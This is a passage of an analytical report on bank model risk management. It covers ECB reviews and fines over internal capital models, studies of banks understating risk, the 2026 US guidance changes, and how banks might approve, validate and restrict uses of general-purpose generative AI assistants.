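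The best public evidence concerns the models that euro-area banks use to calculate capital. These models face the strictest rules, and the ECB has published more about its findings than other supervisors have.

### The ECB's review of internal models

In 2016 the ECB began a review of these models because it worried that banks were reporting different capital needs for similar risks. By 2021, its teams had carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The investigations covered nearly every bank with an approved model, but only the most important credit models at each. The teams used common inspection methods, and staff from the ECB and a second country's supervisor generally checked each draft report for consistency.

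The ECB recorded more than 5,800 findings and put about 30% of them in the top two of its four severity grades. It followed up with 253 decisions, though it was still issuing some of them when it published the results. Of the 253, 74% contained at least one limitation and 30% approved a material change to a model. The ECB estimated that the limitations and approved changes would together raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic 8% requirement, that comes to about €22 billion of capital.

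Banks already had permission to use these models, so either the original approvals had missed a good deal or the models had deteriorated since. The ECB still concluded that banks could generally keep using them, and it restricted the ones that understated capital while the banks fixed them. Finding €275 billion of missing risk-weighted assets was useful, but some of the errors had probably been there for years.

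The number of findings overstates how often banks knowingly broke the rules. National supervisors had interpreted some requirements differently before the ECB took over in 2014, and other requirements had been unclear. The ECB also compared some models with draft standards that weren't yet in force.

### How many findings were about use

Most of the findings concerned how well banks had built their models. Of the investigations into models for lending to households and small businesses, 67% produced at least one high-severity finding about the probability of default. Of those that looked at loss given default (the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower defaults), 95% produced at least one high-severity finding about it. A typical problem was a scoring function that didn't separate risky borrowers from safe ones well enough.

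Some of these quality problems resemble the problems of extending a model. Large companies rarely default, so banks had few defaults of their own to learn from and often used outside data. Some couldn't find data that represented their borrowers, and the ECB imposed more limitations on their models for these loans. The banks had permission to use the models for this purpose, but the evidence supporting that use was weak.

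The ECB separately reviewed how 55 banks governed their credit models. It counted 639 deviations from its guide and 45 findings of non-compliance. The largest group of deviations, 132, came under the heading "model use" and mostly involved problems other than scope creep. Two-thirds of the banks used their models too little, leaving the estimates out of processes such as debt collection and early-warning systems, where supervisors encourage banks to use them. Other deviations in this group concerned outdated ratings and incomplete limits on overrides.

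Changes to models accounted for 89 deviations and seven findings. Some banks had no formal process for classifying changes and extensions, so two teams might have treated the same change differently. Most banks hadn't properly set out how they would re-rate borrowers after a material change. These weaknesses in the controls against unapproved changes don't show that any bank had made one.

The investigations of trading models give the most detailed breakdown. The ECB carried out 31 of them and sorted the findings by topic.

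| Topic | Findings |
|---|---|
| Methods for calculating value at risk | 240 |
| Back-testing required by the capital rules | 159 |
| Scope of the internal model | 152 |
| Models of losses from defaults and rating changes | 120 |
| Validation and internal back-testing | 91 |
| Risks missing from the models | 73 |
| Governance, internal audit and other | 80 |

About a sixth of the findings concerned scope, but these weren't mainly cases of banks using a model too widely either. Many banks had miscalculated their foreign-currency positions. Others had left positions out of the model without a good reason, although it should have covered them. (A bank can save capital this way too, if the alternative treatment is more lenient or the position escapes a capital charge altogether.)

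The closest finding to scope creep was in back-testing. Some banks with permission to model only certain kinds of market risk included market data for other kinds when they calculated the daily gains and losses used to test the model. The test therefore didn't match the approved use, although that doesn't mean the banks were using the model to set capital for the other risks.

Repairing the trading models added little capital compared with the rest of the review. The remedies added €11 billion to risk-weighted assets for market risk, according to the Risk.net article *ECB’s Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks’ market risk models*. Most of the €275 billion therefore came from elsewhere, chiefly credit models.

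The review wasn't designed to find scope creep, so its findings don't show that scope creep is rare. Inspectors mostly checked whether an approved model met the rules, not whether other departments were using it without telling anyone. For the governance topics, they relied on documents, questionnaires and short visits, which, like an owner's signed attestation, are unlikely to expose secret use. The review also covered only approved capital models, so it would have missed a marketing scorecard that was being used for lending decisions.

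### Whether banks bias their estimates

Economists have instead studied whether banks' risk estimates are too low where low estimates reduce the capital they must hold. Their results matter here because the same motive could lead a bank to extend a model to loans whose risk the model understates.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) used data on individual business loans in Germany. Banks there had moved to model-based capital requirements one portfolio at a time, so a bank could at the same time have some loans whose capital depended on its own estimates and others whose capital came from the standard table. The paper found that the default rates banks estimated when setting capital were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights than the others but defaulted more often. The banks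 also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the lenders knew these loans were riskier.

The data cover the financial crisis and its aftermath, which could explain part of this. A model built on calmer years will underestimate defaults in a crisis even if its developers were honest. But the crisis is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two groups, because it also affected the loans on the standard table.

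Selection is harder to rule out. Suppose the true default rate is 2%, and a bank's developers produce two equally good models, one predicting 1.5% and the other 2.5%. If managers always choose the lower figure, the bank will underestimate the default rate by half a percentage point without anyone falsifying a number. The bank could also move a portfolio to the model-based approach sooner if its model happens to produce low estimates. Behn, Haselmann and Vig reported in a later version of their paper, published in 2022, that banks with more to gain understated risk more, but either selection or deliberate distortion would produce that pattern.

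Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided some of these problems by looking at syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Each bank estimates the borrower's risk separately, so Plosser and Santos could compare estimates for the same company at the same time. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. In an earlier version of the paper, the differences across a whole portfolio reached one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third.

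Banks can honestly disagree about a borrower's default risk because some try to predict next year's defaults, while others estimate an average over good and bad years. The ECB's review found banks at many points between the two. This difference in method explains why estimates vary, but it doesn't so easily explain why the lower ones come from banks that are short of capital. Those banks might have worse modelling teams. Plosser and Santos found that these banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well, which would fit either poor models or lenders who didn't believe the figures their bank gave its supervisor. But poor modelling alone should produce overestimates as well as underestimates.

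The same pattern appears in trading. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days on which banks lost more than their reported value at risk. At a 99% confidence level, a bank should have two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. When a bank's equity fell, the bank had substantially more such days in the next quarter.

A market shock could cause both, by reducing the bank's equity and making prices more volatile than the model predicts. This is plausible because value-at-risk models often adjust slowly. The ECB found that 22 of the 31 banks it investigated calculated value at risk from roughly a year of past prices, so a calm year could keep the figure low well into a crisis. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng tried to separate the explanations by using a step in the Basel rules where the benefit of underreporting changes. Banks'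 behaviour around that step supported the explanation that they were trying to save capital.

Together, the three studies are good evidence that banks' estimates lean in the direction that saves them money. I don't think any one of them is strong evidence that banks do this on purpose.

They also don't measure scope creep, since the banks had permission to use each model where they used it. A bank could stay within its approved uses and still hold too little capital.

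The research also shows that such problems are hard to see from inside one bank. A validator who examines only that bank's estimate for a borrower cannot know that five other lenders consider the same borrower riskier, whereas supervisors can compare estimates across banks.

### Penalties for breaking the terms of a permission

The ECB's penalties are the best public evidence of misuse. In the clearest case, a European subsidiary of Bank of America used its internal model to calculate capital for options on government bonds, knowing that its permission didn't cover them, according to the ECB's *Imposition of an administrative penalty on BofA Securities Europe SA* (2026). The bank could have applied for an extension but didn't. It underreported its risk-weighted assets for six consecutive quarters, from the end of 2022 to March 2024, and the ECB fined it €6.2 million.

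This is scope creep in the strict sense, but it didn't happen unnoticed, because people at the bank knew where the limit was. Better records would have made little difference, although a system that refused to run the model on unapproved products might have helped.

The ECB fined the German bank Helaba €6.825 million over its value-at-risk model. It found in *Imposition of an administrative penalty on Landesbank Hessen-Thüringen Girozentrale* (2023) that the bank had knowingly postponed some updates to the model in 2020 and, when it resumed them, had also changed its method without the required approval.

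Helaba gave a different account of its motives. In its *Statement on ECB sanction decision* (2023), the bank said that it had adjusted a limited number of parameters to reflect its risks better after the pandemic caused erratic price movements. It had assumed that it didn't need approval, and later conceded that this was wrong. The ECB and Helaba agree that the bank made an unapproved change, but disagree about whether it meant to break the rules. Helaba's explanation is at least plausible. In a crisis, the staff who run a model have good reasons to adjust it quickly, and they can easily regard an adjustment that lowers the capital requirement as a correction.

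The ECB had set floors under some of the risk calculations of Crédit Mutuel, a French bank, to compensate for faults in its models. The bank didn't apply them between May 2021 and April 2022. The ECB (2024) called this serious negligence because its decisions had stated the floors clearly. A numerical floor is about the easiest kind of limit to build into software, so this failure gives reason to doubt that banks will reliably follow vaguer ones.

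The ECB (2026) fined Banque Internationale à Luxembourg (BIL) for intentionally not using its approved models to calculate expected losses on loans already in default. Those calculations could have required the bank to deduct more from its capital. A bank can therefore gain by using its model too little, and approval can require it to use a model as well as allow it to.

The other recent cases mainly involve faulty models and late repairs. The ECB (2024) fined BNP Paribas Fortis €10.4 million for relying on models in which it had identified severe deficiencies. The bank told the ECB only after it had built replacements, seven years after finding the problems, according to Finadium's *ECB fines BNPP Fortis €10.4mn for reporting miscalculated RWA*. Belfius missed a deadline for putting approved changes into use, according to Finadium's *ECB fines Belgian bank €6.9mn for internal models breach*.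 Three Baltic banks in the SEB group went 26 months without developing an adequate way to add a safety margin to their estimates, according to Finadium's *ECB fines SEB Baltics €1.2mn for internal models breach*.

| Bank | Type of breach | Duration | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BofA Securities Europe | Unapproved extension | Six quarters | €6.2 million |
| Helaba | Postponed updates and an unapproved change | Three quarters | €6.825 million |
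| Crédit Mutuel | Restrictions not applied | About a year | €3.54 million |
| BIL | Approved models not used | Three quarters | €3.255 million |
| BNP Paribas Fortis | Known deficiencies | 31 quarters | €10.4 million |
| Belfius | Missed deadline for changes | From January 2024 | €6.94 million |
| SEB's Baltic banks | Missing safety margins | 26 months | €1.24 million |

Only one of these seven cases is plainly an unapproved extension. One case is too few to estimate how common such extensions are, and the ECB doesn't find every breach or fine every one it finds. The categories in the ECB's *Published sanctions and statistics* don't give a reliable total either, because the ECB files the Bank of America and Helaba cases under "reporting", along with other kinds of misreporting, and the Crédit Mutuel case under "capital requirements".

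The annual totals have the same limitation because they have no separate category for internal models. Euro-area supervisors imposed 152 penalties in 2025, 53% of which concerned internal governance, according to the ECB's *Annual Report on sanctioning activities in the SSM in 2025* (2026).

### Whether the fines are large enough

A fine deters a bank only if it outweighs what the bank expects to gain. The ECB didn't publish how much capital Bank of America's subsidiary saved, but if capital costs a bank 10% a year, the subsidiary would have broken even on the fine of about €6.2 million by avoiding €41 million of capital for 18 months. At the 8% requirement, that would mean understating risk-weighted assets by a little over €500 million.

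The break-even point is lower if the bank thinks it may not be fined. With a 50% chance of a fine, €21 million of avoided capital would be enough. The break-even point also falls as the breach goes on. Over 31 quarters, a bank would need to avoid only about €13 million of capital to save €10.4 million, the fine that BNP Paribas Fortis paid.

These fines are small for banks of this size. Helaba's was the second-largest the ECB had imposed at the time, yet it was less than 3.5% of the bank's 2021 net profit, which Reuters' *ECB fines Germany's Helaba for misrepresenting risk* (2023) gives as more than €200 million. A fined bank also has to repair its systems, its managers have to explain themselves, and the supervisor may trust its next application less. Losing permission to use the model could cost the bank far more than the fine.

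Penalties also come late. In the Bank of America, Helaba, Crédit Mutuel and BIL cases, the ECB decided on or announced the fine roughly two years after the breach ended. The supervisor may have stopped the breach much earlier, but other banks did not learn of the consequences until the fine.

### Missing figures in Britain and America

There appears to be no public count of how often the PRA has found banks in Britain falling short of SS1/23, or of how many of those findings involved a model used outside its intended purpose. The principles have applied only since May 2024, so any record would be short. The PRA expects banks to report such exceptions to their senior management, so many of the relevant figures should already exist inside the banks.

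The United States had SR 11-7 for 15 years, but there appears to be no public count of findings under it that separates misuse from faulty models. Examination reports are confidential. Outsiders know the JPMorgan case in detail because a Senate subcommittee obtained JPMorgan's documents after the bank lost billions of dollars. Such cases are a poor sample, since an unapproved use that an examiner caught early would never have led to a Senate investigation. The public record therefore probably makes the American regime look worse at preventing small problems than it was, and gives almost no information about how many it missed.

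Supervisors could fix much of this without naming any banks. The ECB has already published anonymous totals for dozens of modelling topics. It could add the number of unapproved uses, how long each lasted and whether the bank or the inspectors found it. The last item would be especially useful, because a regime is working better when banks find most of their own breaches than when they wait for an inspection.

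### The cost of the American rules

The case for relaxing the US guidance in 2026 rested largely on cost. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo to its clients, describes how detailed the old regime had become. Every year, banks were supposed to review their models and have their boards or the boards' delegates approve model policies. The agencies had also suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. For products bought from vendors, they had wanted evidence of how the vendor developed the model and a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it.

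All this was formally optional, but the agencies had repeatedly called it a "supervisory expectation". Banks couldn't be sure what examiners would do if they ignored it, so the cautious response was to comply with everything. The agencies had tried to reduce the burden before, in a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. They described the guidance as non-binding and said some simple tools, such as those that flag transactions on a single factor, needn't count as models.

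The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC attributed the 2026 revision to their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) emphasised that a bank should fit its controls to its size, complexity and the risks of its models. Under this approach, a bank with a few simple models shouldn't need controls as extensive as those of a bank with thousands.

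A rough calculation shows why banks wanted this. Suppose a bank has 2,000 models and spends 20 hours a year reviewing each one. That takes 40,000 hours, or 25 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours each. If the bank reviews its 1,200 least important models only every three years, it needs 15 reviewers. It could save the cost of the other ten, or have them examine the remaining 800 models much more thoroughly.

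With less frequent reviews, banks take longer to detect that a model's use has spread. If the spread happens at a random point between reviews, and the reviewers always notice it, the average delay is half the interval. For those 1,200 models, the average would rise from six months to 18, and the longest delay from one year to three. The longer delay may be acceptable for a model that predicts how many branch visitors will want an appointment, but it is not for the bicycle-loan model that spread to car loans, and the two may be in the same tier. The monitoring that the agencies suggest for immaterial models would shorten the delay only if it covered who uses a model as well as how accurate it is.

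Domino's objection to the narrower definition of a model deserves a little less weight because its software business benefits from wider rules. But even Sullivan & Cromwell, which generally welcomed the flexibility, advised banks that depend heavily on vendors to think carefully before dropping contingency plans for vendor models.

It is less clear how much the change weakens enforcement. Examiners can still object to unsafe practices, as KPMG (2026) points out. But an unapproved use often looks harmless until losses appear, so an examiner who objects early may struggle to show that the practice is already unsafe. Under the old guidance, the examiner could have cited a missing validation.

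Neither banks nor critics have published good figures on what the old rules cost banks or how much misuse they caught. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the agencies adopted both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance without first inviting public comment, so neither group had a formal occasion to present such evidence. The industry is probably right that annual reviews of trivial models wasted effort. That doesn't show that the rules on a model's purpose, restrictions and extensions were also wasteful, and those rules cost much less to keep. A bank can drop the annual review of a minor model and still record who is allowed to use it.

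The relaxation allows a new comparison between British and American banks. British banks must still track how models are used against their intended use, while American banks have more freedom, and some large groups operate under both regimes. If the PRA and the US agencies counted unapproved uses in the same way for a few years, they could see whether the American figure rose. The US agencies said in April that they planned to request information on model risk management, including banks' use of AI, and the count could start there.

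## Choosing what to approve when an AI system has no fixed use

Every control described so far starts from a statement of what a model is for. The credit card scorecard is recorded as being for card applicants, so reviewers test it on them, and the bank can recognise using it for car loans as an extension. A bank that buys a language model as a general-purpose assistant for all its staff has no such statement, so it has to decide what it is approving before it can decide how to test the assistant.

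### Where the usual steps fail

An accurate purpose statement for the assistant, such as "helps employees read, write and analyse text", would rule out almost nothing. A narrower one, such as "summarises loan files", would give reviewers something to test, but it would describe only one of the many things employees do with the assistant.

Reviewers also lack much of their usual evidence about how the developers built the model. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, consider it virtually impossible to check the integrity of a language model's training data because there is so much of it. They work at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, but the paper gives their own views, not the bank's.

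Outcomes analysis is harder still. A bank can check a scorecard's prediction against whether the borrower repaid, but no later event shows whether a summary of a loan file was right. Two good summaries can differ in almost every word, and the assistant may answer the same request differently when it is repeated. Reviewers can check whether a summary omits or invents anything, but marketing drafts and answers about bank policy would each need a different test. A single performance figure for the assistant would average over tasks that have little in common.

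Requiring approval to extend an AI system's use fails because an employee can start a new use by typing one more sentence, without proposing it to anyone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list this as "usage risk", which is higher for a language model because it can serve many purposes without modification.

Most of these steps work again once someone describes a particular use. "Summarise complaint calls for the customer service team", for example, has a purpose, a population of calls and a standard for a good summary. But the bank can't describe every use in advance, so it may need to approve something other than individual uses.

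### Four things a bank could approve

Approving the model itself takes only one review, and that review is the right place for questions that matter for every use, such as where the developer stores the bank's data and whether it may train on them. But approving the model doesn't establish that it is good enough for any particular job. If the bank announces that the assistant is "approved", employees may reasonably conclude that they can use it for anything. The developer may also replace the approved model several times a year.

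A use case is a single application of the system, described by its users, data, permitted actions and decision. It is the closest equivalent to a scorecard's validated use, and reviewers can test it properly. The drawback is that a general-purpose system can have a great many use cases. If each approval takes six weeks, employees with a ten-minute task will probably go ahead without one, and the bank's list of approved uses will cover little of what employees do with the system.

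Approved uses can also combine into one that nobody approved. A loan officer might ask the assistant to summarise a file, then list the ways the applicant falls short of the lending policy, then draft a letter declining the loan. A bank could sensibly approve each of these uses on its own. But an officer who makes all three requests without reading the file has let the assistant make the decision. Reviewers therefore need to look at the whole process leading to a decision as well as the individual requests.

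The bank could instead approve classes of uses, ranked by how much harm a mistake would do. Employees could start low-risk uses immediately, and reviewers could concentrate on the rest. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). This approach depends on putting each use in the right class, but the person who chooses the class is usually the employee who wants to start, and who therefore gains from choosing a low-risk one.

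Finally, the bank could approve a set of permitted data and actions, and leave the purposes open. An assistant that can't read customer records or send messages can do only limited damage by itself, whatever an employee asks of it. The bank can check these limits without knowing anyone's intentions, and software can enforce many of them. But permissions control only what the assistant does, and much of the risk comes from what people do with its answers. An assistant that can only read loan files can still advise an officer to decline an applicant, and the officer can follow the advice. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an assistant that can both read customer files and send email can send a customer's file to the wrong person.

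### Counting the approvals

Suppose a bank identifies 200 tasks for the assistant, has ten departments, and sorts its data into three classes (public, internal and customer data). If it approves each combination separately, it has

200 × 10 × 3 = 6,000

combinations to consider. Many would never occur, since the legal department has no reason to summarise complaint calls. On the other hand, the count leaves out reliance. If the bank also distinguished between drafts that an employee rewrites, recommendations that an employee usually accepts and answers that nobody checks, there would be 18,000.

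Testing every combination would be impractical. As with the audit samples, reading 300 outputs for each combination would give reviewers about a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error if the rate is 1%, so finding none would be fairly good evidence of a lower rate. For 6,000 combinations, they would have to read 1.8 million outputs. At ten minutes each, that would take 300,000 hours, or a year's work for about 188 people. Each new task would add another 30 combinations, and a fourth class of data would add 2,000.

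Four levels of consequence and three levels of permission give only 12 classes. The examples in this grid are invented.

| If the assistant makes a mistake | It sees only what the employee supplies | It can read bank records | It can change records or send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wastes the employee's time | Rewording an email | Finding an internal policy | Booking a meeting room |
| It misleads colleagues | Summarising a public report | Summarising complaint calls | Updating a project log |
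| It harms a customer or costs money, but the bank can put it right | Drafting a letter about fees | Summarising a loan file | Refunding a fee |
| It does serious or lasting harm | Advising on a legal deadline | Recommending whether to lend | Freezing an account |

Reading 300 outputs for each class would take 600 hours. A new task would need a place in the grid but wouldn't create a new class.

Approving uses by class saves work because it treats different uses as if they were alike. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives a warning from the early 2000s, when the market and regulators for a time treated everything with an AAA credit rating as low-risk. The rating covered both good corporate debt and the senior slices of complicated securities built from other mortgage securities. A class of AI uses can also group together uses with different risks. For example, summarising a typed loan file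 and summarising one full of scanned handwriting belong in the same cell of the grid, but the assistant may be much worse at the second.

The 12 classes contain an average of 500 combinations each. Suppose employees use all 500 combinations in one class equally often, and five have a serious error rate of 60% while the other 495 have a rate of about 0.4%. The average for the class is 1%. In a random sample of 300 outputs, reviewers would expect about three errors, about two of them from the five bad uses. The class would look acceptable to them, with a few isolated mistakes.

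A quick remedy is to read more outputs from any use that produces an error. Reading another 20 for each of the three errors would take ten hours. About 12 of the 20 would be wrong in a bad use, and probably none in an ordinary one. The extra reading would expose about two of the five bad uses. The other three would go unnoticed until later samples, or possibly for years if employees seldom use the system that way.

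A bank can combine the four units. It could review the model once for security and contract terms, set permissions that no use may exceed, open the lower classes to everyone, and require a separate approval for each use in the highest ones. Suppose 60 combinations need their own approval. Testing 300 outputs for each would take 3,000 hours, or about a year's work for two reviewers. That is manageable, at least until the developer releases a new version of the model and the bank has to find out how many of the 60 results still hold.

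### How to validate one use

Bhattacharyya and colleagues set out a validation scheme that starts from a use case. Several independent groups in the bank assess the risks of that use. The use then receives a rating based on how much the business relies on the output, how much damage errors would do, how complex the modelling is, and whether the necessary controls are feasible. Developers test the application, validators review their results and run their own tests, and the bank puts the controls in place before anyone uses the application.

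The scheme keeps the three parts of validation from the 2011 US guidance but changes the tests. In its example, an application summarises customers' phone calls to identify their complaints. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers would ask why the developers chose this language model and these instructions, and whether a simpler method would do, such as copying the most important sentences from the transcript.

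For outcomes analysis, reviewers would score each summary on whether it captures the key points, gets the facts right and reads fluently. For an application that retrieves documents and then answers from them, they would check whether it found the right passages, whether those passages support each statement, and whether the answer addresses the question. They can also replace words with synonyms or add misspellings, and see whether the meaning of the output changes when it shouldn't. Another test groups the inputs by subject or style and looks for groups with poor results, to find bad uses that an average score would hide.

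Human reviewers are expensive, so the scheme also uses automated checks for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. One method asks the language model the same question several times and compares the answers, on the assumption that invented details will vary. It would miss a mistake that the model makes every time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also want people to read a sample, to measure how often the automated check is wrong.

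That measurement matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose a checker flags 90% of bad summaries but also 5% of good ones. If it flags 6.7% of all summaries, the bank can estimate the true share of bad ones as

(6.7% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) = 2%.

If the checker really flags 6% of good summaries, the estimate is (6.7% − 6%)/(90% − 6%), or about 0.8%. A change of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate therefore cuts the estimate by more than half. The bank would also have to measure the checker separately for each kind of task, because a checker that works on complaint calls may not work on credit reports.

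The controls in the scheme include locking an application to its approved task, keeping records of how people use it, and having an expert review every output before it informs a decision. These suit the phone-call application well, but they are less suited to another of the paper's categories, in which employees ask an open-ended assistant for first drafts of marketing, legal or policy documents. Locking the assistant to one task would defeat its purpose, so the bank has to rely more on training, warnings and filters, and it will have much less evidence about any particular use.

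### What banks do in practice

Banks publish little detail about how they approve uses of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's bank supervisor, reviewed several banks' practices. The banks mostly limited generative AI to assisting employees and improving internal operations, and kept it away from direct contact with customers. They also tested language models for particular use cases. In effect, they approved individual use cases whose consequences were limited.

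In April 2026, Xiao's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* described banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. By the middle of the year, US examiners were asking banks how they used AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, according to Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters. The questions covered AI in general, so they don't show how much banks were using generative AI in those areas.

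### The exclusion in SR 26-2

SR 26-2, the main guidance on models, doesn't help US banks make this choice. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both. Agentic AI carries out a series of actions, such as looking up a record and then sending a payment, with limited human direction. As with simple tools, the agencies leave the controls to the bank's general risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, including a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants.

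The agencies defined the guidance's scope by technology, so a bank can move outside it without changing the decision it is making. Suppose a bank replaces its machine-learning scorecard with a language model that reads the same applications and gives each one a probability of default. The output is still a quantitative estimate with the same effect on applicants, but the new system is generative AI, so the guidance does not apply to it.

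The request for information that the OCC and the other agencies planned in April doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence". Following an executive order from the autumn of 2026, the OCC uses this term for the technologies that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, together with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The term therefore covers even an assistant that rewords emails, whereas most writing about AI uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 still covers the rest.

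The framework has sixteen components, and the first is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". The OCC describes purpose here as the actions that a system may execute, which combines a use case with a set of permissions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists what a bank may record before it deploys a system and after any material change:

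- what the system is for, and what it isn't for
- who or what may call on it
- which data and systems it may access
- which actions it could take
- when a person has to review its work or suspend it

For the loan-file assistant, the record might state that the lending team can request summaries, that the assistant can access loan files but not the system that records decisions, and that it must not recommend whether to lend. Model inventories don't usually list who or what can make requests, but this is useful to add because a request may come from another AI system.

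The OCC ranks risk by the possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how much human oversight there is, with less weight on technical sophistication. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may also consider whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how broad the system's permissions are. These factors partly fill a gap in the older inventories, which had no separate item for reliance.

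The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. A human on the loop needs what the law firm calls "practical ability to intervene", which depends on volume. If an agent makes 2,000 payments an hour, one person watching it has 1.8 seconds for each. A bank that described this as human oversight would put the use in too low a class.

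The framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations, according to Morrison Foerster, and the OCC doesn't require banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk. But banks typically comply closely with such guidance, as Schroeder (2026) noted in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. Many will probably assume that examiners will ask for everything the guidance says they "may" record. That would at least produce a record of permitted uses, but it could also bring back the uncertainty about optional rules that banks disliked under SR 11-7.

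### State, British, Canadian and Singaporean rules

US state supervisors acted before the OCC. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a framework to help state examiners assess AI at banks and other licensed financial firms, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. The framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Many of these are far below the $30 billion in assets at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant, so the framework covers banks that the federal guidance mostly doesn't. The framework also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

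In Britain, the PRA's general principles for models cover generative AI, and OSFI's guideline will do the same in Canada from May 2027. A smaller British bank that doesn't have permission to use its own model to calculate capital could still run the same assistant without having to follow the PRA's principles.

Both regulators organise their expectations around the model, which is awkward for an assistant with hundreds of uses. A bank could make one inventory entry with a long list of approved uses, or a separate entry for each use. Separate entries seem better, because each use then gets its own risk rating. A single rating would either burden the harmless uses or be too low for the riskier ones.

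In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk that are closer to the idea of classes. They would cover generative AI and AI agents at all financial institutions MAS supervises. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate its risk by its impact, complexity and how much they rely on it.

| Source | Does it cover generative AI? | What it asks banks or examiners to look at |
|---|---|---|
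| SR 26-2 (US) | No | The bank's general risk management decides |
| OCC framework (US) | Yes, for examiners | Each use, by consequence, autonomy and oversight |
| State playbook (US) | Yes, for examiners | Risk tiers |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Yes, at banks with permission for capital models | Each model, with its intended and actual use |
| E-23 (Canada) | Yes, from May 2027 | Each model, with its approved uses and autonomy |
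| MAS proposal (Singapore) | Yes | AI risk by impact, complexity and reliance |

### Whether model rules should cover generative AI

The argument for the American exclusion is that the old rules fit badly. According to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the agencies designed SR 11-7 for deterministic statistical models, which always give the same output for the same input. Applying it rigidly to language models left banks unsure how to comply and slowed even careful projects. The American Bankers Association, an industry group, welcomed the change, saying it made room for responsible innovation.

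The pace of change is another reason for the lack of detailed guidance. Regulators have signalled that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, according to Stanley (2026) in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. If the agencies had written detailed tests for the language models of 2024, banks might now be running those tests on agents that work quite differently. Stanley adds that banks still have to deal with the risks, even without guidance.

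The main objection is that the agencies removed one set of expectations without replacing it. The American Banker article supports the removal but describes the lack of a replacement as dangerous. The OCC's framework has since narrowed the gap, but it covers only the banks the OCC supervises and serves only as advice to examiners. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

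Some of the disagreement is about whether examiners need new tools. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that they already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely. Examiners keep their general powers over unsafe practices, but they may struggle to use those powers before losses appear, as with other unapproved uses.

The old rules fit an open-ended assistant very poorly, for the reasons given earlier, but they fit much better when the bank is approving a described use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept all three parts of SR 11-7's validation and found tests for each, although some are still immature. The poor fit is therefore a good reason not to demand full validation of every email the assistant drafts, but it does little to justify exempting a language model that recommends whom to lend to.

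A line drawn by use would work better than the present one. Where a bank would have to validate a conventional model before letting it influence a decision, it could also validate a generative system used in that role. It could handle all other uses by class and permissions. Banks could then no longer avoid validation by replacing a scorecard with a language model, and employees could still use one to reword emails. This approach would miss a loan officer who asks an approved summariser to assess an applicant, because the bank's records would still list the system as a summary tool.

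## Keeping a general-purpose AI system within its permitted uses

A bank that doesn't want its loan-file assistant to recommend whether to lend has several ways to enforce that limit. Some rely much more than others on employees following rules and on the model behaving as intended.

### Policies, training and unapproved tools

A written policy is the weakest control, because it works only if employees remember, understand and choose to follow it. Precise wording helps. A loan officer can check a request against "don't ask the assistant whether to approve an application" but not against "use AI responsibly". Training can cover the cases that a short rule leaves open. For example, an officer who asks "does anything in this file look worrying?" hasn't asked for a recommendation but will probably get something close to one, so the bank should tell officers whether they may ask that question.

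Unlike the stronger controls, policy also applies to tools the bank doesn't run. If an employee photographs a loan file and uploads it to a public chatbot from a personal phone, the bank's instructions, filters and logs don't cover the upload. The bank can block chatbot websites on its own laptops, but not on the employee's phone.

Surveys are the usual way to estimate how many employees use unapproved AI tools, but the results can be misleading when many employees don't answer. Suppose a bank invites 1,000 employees to take an anonymous survey, 200 answer, and 80 of those admit to using an unapproved tool for work. The reported share would be 40%, but the true share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 800 had used one, to 88%, if all of them had. Inviting more people wouldn't help if the same sorts of people kept declining to answer.

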